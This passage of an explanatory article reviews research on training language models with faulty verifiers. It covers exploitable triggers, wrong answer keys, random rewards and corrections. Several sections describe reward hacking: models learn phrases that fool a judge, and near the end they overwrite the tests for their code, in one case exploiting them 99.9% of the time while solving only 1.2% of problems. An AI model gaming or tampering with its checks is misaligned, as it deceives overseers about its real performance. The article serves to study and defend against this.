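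The effect also depends on how reliably the trigger works. When "python" earned a false reward only 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy first fell, then began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models didn't exploit the error, and training was almost normal. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a conditional advantage that was too low, but that quantity uses the true reward, so it doesn't depend on how often the verifier errs. A more likely reason is that fake code can earn only about 0.5 or 0.8 on average, while a correct sum always earns 1. Fake code earns more at first because the model's ordinary answers are right only about 20% of the time. Once the model gets good enough at sums, fake code earns less than the average answer, and training discourages it.

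A model also can't learn a trigger that it never writes. Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions. The model never wrote "python" during training, and it learned almost as if the verifier were accurate.

Models also find triggers that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which a language-model judge tended to accept phrases that might begin a solution. By the end, 94.26% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Ordinary programs can have the same weakness. One that checked answers to logic puzzles tested only whether a proposed rule gave the right labels for the examples, and models learned to list the labels instead of finding the rule.

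### Wrong answer keys and leaky tests

A model can't exploit some systematic errors by learning a single phrase. If an answer key is wrong for some questions, for example, no one phrase will match all the wrong entries.

Earlier work had reported that models learn almost as well from entirely wrong answer keys as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked the key used in that work and found that at least 16% of its "wrong" answers were right. They removed these, which left 12,769 problems, each paired with a wrong answer from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When they trained the same model on this key, it scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with a correct key, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. Averaged over five sets of problems, the drop in score grew steadily from 1.5 points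 with 10% wrong entries to 9.8 with 100%.

Gupta and Joshi class these errors as ones a model can't exploit, but that is only partly true here. The model received 149% more reward from the wrong answer key than from the correct one, because the wrong key contained answers it already tended to give, and training therefore reinforced the model's existing mistakes.

Mistakes by human annotators did similar damage. Zhu and Kang took 600 exercises in translating questions into database queries, found that 372 of the reference queries were wrong, and corrected them. Five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate when trained on the original set than on the corrected one.

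Incomplete software tests did much less harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* trained models from three families on short programming exercises whose original tests accept some wrong programs. According to Gupta and Joshi, the weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new exercises by only 0.20. The share of falsely accepted programs did not grow in any of the three families. Close to half of the extra reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on exercises whose weak tests could have been identified in advance. A bug that passes one exercise's tests usually doesn't help on the next, so the model has little to learn from it. It could learn more from a trick that works on every exercise, such as rewriting the tests.

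When a verifier rejects correct answers for trivial reasons, the trained model performs moderately worse. In a mathematics experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, correcting these rejections raised the final score from 51.82 to 54.46.

These results explain most of the apparent conflict between papers that find models robust to errors and those that find errors destructive. Lv and colleagues reversed rewards at random, while Zhu and Kang used incorrect answer keys that rewarded particular wrong answers.

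### Why do random rewards help some models?

Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for accurate rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers have proposed three explanations for how a model can improve with rewards that carry no information about the answer.

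One explanation involves clipping, which limits how far an update can change the model. If the limit is 20%, a word with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024, but a word with a probability of 0.9 never reaches its upper limit, because no probability can exceed 1. Over many random updates, this favours whatever the model already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to reason in computer code, which suits mathematics problems.

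Another possible explanation for the gains from random rewards is that the model's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.60% of them, against 3.80% for Llama-3.1-8B. Random rewards may therefore help it recall answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) supports this explanation and reports that only correct rewards gave stable gains on a new test that couldn't have been in the training data.

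According to the third, the bias from clipping is too small to matter, and random rewards can help any model that is already strong at the task. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) did find some gains outside the Qwen family. Uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle. The model almost never reasoned in code, before or after training, so a preference for code can't explain those gains.

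The studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models, so the dispute remains open. Two other results suggest that reinforcement learning can raise scores without teaching much. Lv and colleagues rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B for phrases such as "First, I need to" without checking its answers. Its MATH-500 score peaked at 70.21%, then fell because the model kept reconsidering its answers until it ran out of space. Before Egashira and colleagues trained their Qwen model, it solved 20.6% of the sums at the standard level of randomness and 53.3% when they made its choice of words less random. Training that only makes a model more predictable could produce some of the same gain.

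If a Qwen model improves on an old mathematics test even with random rewards, its improvement with a faulty verifier is little evidence of how much damage the errors do. This matters for nearly all the research on faulty verifiers. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen. Most tasks were mathematical, few models had more than 32 billion parameters, and several central results come from a single run.

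The experiments of Egashira and colleagues are less exposed to this problem. They generated new sums, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers, and the pattern held for OLMo and in three repeated runs. But a verifier with one artificial error is simpler than a real one. When they combined the rule against English with the reward for "Certainly", Qwen switched to Chinese and rarely used the word, so its training was only delayed, while OLMo collapsed completely.

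### Correcting the gradient

The correction for random errors replaces each reward with a surrogate whose average equals the true reward. It has no effect if applied before GRPO normalizes the rewards. At a 10% flip rate, for example, rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0 become 1.125, −0.125, −0.125 and −0.125. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation then gives advantages of 1.73 for the first and −0.58 for the others, the same as without the correction.

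*Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *Noise-corrected GRPO* therefore correct the update after this step. Cai and colleagues offer two corrections. The backward correction uses surrogate rewards and requires both the false positive and false negative rates. The forward correction requires only the false negative rate, which a small second verifier can estimate by rechecking about 10% of rejected answers. *Noise-corrected GRPO* also tries to recover the standard deviation that accurate rewards would have had, since random flips distort it more on some questions than others.

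Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the verifier wrongly rejected certain formats. With real verifiers, it gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over an ordinary rule-based checker. *Noise-corrected GRPO* gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics with reward models whose error rates were estimated from labelled examples. Egashira and colleagues think the correction of Cai and colleagues in effect changes the learning rate. If so, it can speed up learning that random errors have slowed, but can't change what the model learns.

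Zhu and Kang's experiment supports this. They made half the answer key wrong and gave the forward correction the true error rates. The correction did no better overall than plain GRPO, and neither did four other improved algorithms. All of them stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below plain GRPO with a correct key. The correction also brought no consistent gain on the database exercises, and it made one model significantly worse.

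Knowing the verifier's error rates doesn't help because they are averages over all questions. The verifier makes no mistakes on questions where the answer key is right, but where the key is wrong, it rejects every right answer and accepts some wrong ones, so the factor for that question is negative. A single correction applied to every question can't reverse the updates where the key is wrong without spoiling them where it is right, so the designer has to find the wrong entries.

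Neither correction has been tested on an error the model can trigger, and there is little reason to expect either to work, because an answer containing "python" would still earn the highest reward available.

### Better verifiers and trusted checks

A more accurate verifier often improves the trained model less than its accuracy suggests. Gupta and Joshi describe one that was far more accurate than a common rule-based checker but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. Consulting a small language model only when the rule-based checker rejects an answer added 2.6 to 2.8 points and took 6% more time per step. That addresses false negatives, but a second judge can introduce false positives. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a language model as a verifier, and the policy learned to exploit it after about 450 steps.

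A more direct defence is to train the judge to reject known triggers. In the experiment where half of the runs collapsed, this reduced the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42. It also prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused on two datasets. But when the researchers searched for new triggers, they found some that fooled the retrained judges 8.75% to 31% of the time. For leaky software tests, repairing the 18 worst sets removed about half of the false acceptances.

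Egashira and colleagues used an accurate verifier for some training steps and the faulty one for the rest. For errors that had caused a plateau, using the accurate verifier in one step out of ten was enough to recover most of the lost performance, though training took longer. With the "python" error, the model still collapsed at that rate, and preventing the collapse required the accurate verifier in every second step.

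In most cases the models kept writing the trigger but combined it with correct sums. Once every answer contained the trigger, the faulty verifier accepted them all and produced no advantages, so the models learned only from the steps with accurate marks. The method is therefore expensive when accurate marks are, and the trained model still writes a trigger that is irrelevant to the task.

### Does the model act like an adversary?

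A model that learns to trigger the verifier's errors causes much the same damage as an adversary who targets particular actions. The errors concentrate on the behaviour that earns the most false reward instead of being spread over the model's answers. Unlike an adversary limited to 100 changes, the "python" rule can also reward every answer for as long as training lasts.

The verifier is more like the shower robot's sensor, which has no aim and follows a fixed rule. The verifier's rule doesn't change in response to the model either. Its errors become more common only because the model learns to produce more of the outputs that the verifier misjudges, so training with a verifier like this doesn't require a defence against an opponent who changes tactics.

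The comparison with an adversary fits better when a model can change its own verifier, for example by overwriting the tests for its code. Gupta and Joshi describe runs in which the model's early attempts to tamper failed, it went back to solving the task, and later attempts succeeded. This happened most readily when honest solutions rarely earned a reward. In one case, the model eventually exploited the tests in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. The same trial and error that teaches a model arithmetic can produce this behaviour without any intention to do harm.

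The retrained judges prevented every collapse even though a deliberate search could still fool them. This may be because a model in training learns only from answers it writes, while a person attacking a verifier can search for weaknesses that no model would find by chance. A designer who needs to guard only against the model may therefore need to block only the triggers it is likely to write.

These triggers depend on the model's earlier training. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, only two of eight models learned to overwrite their tests through reinforcement learning alone, and their true performance levelled off. Researchers then trained six models on another model's solutions, 1.2% of which overwrote the tests. Two of the six began overwriting their tests within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed.
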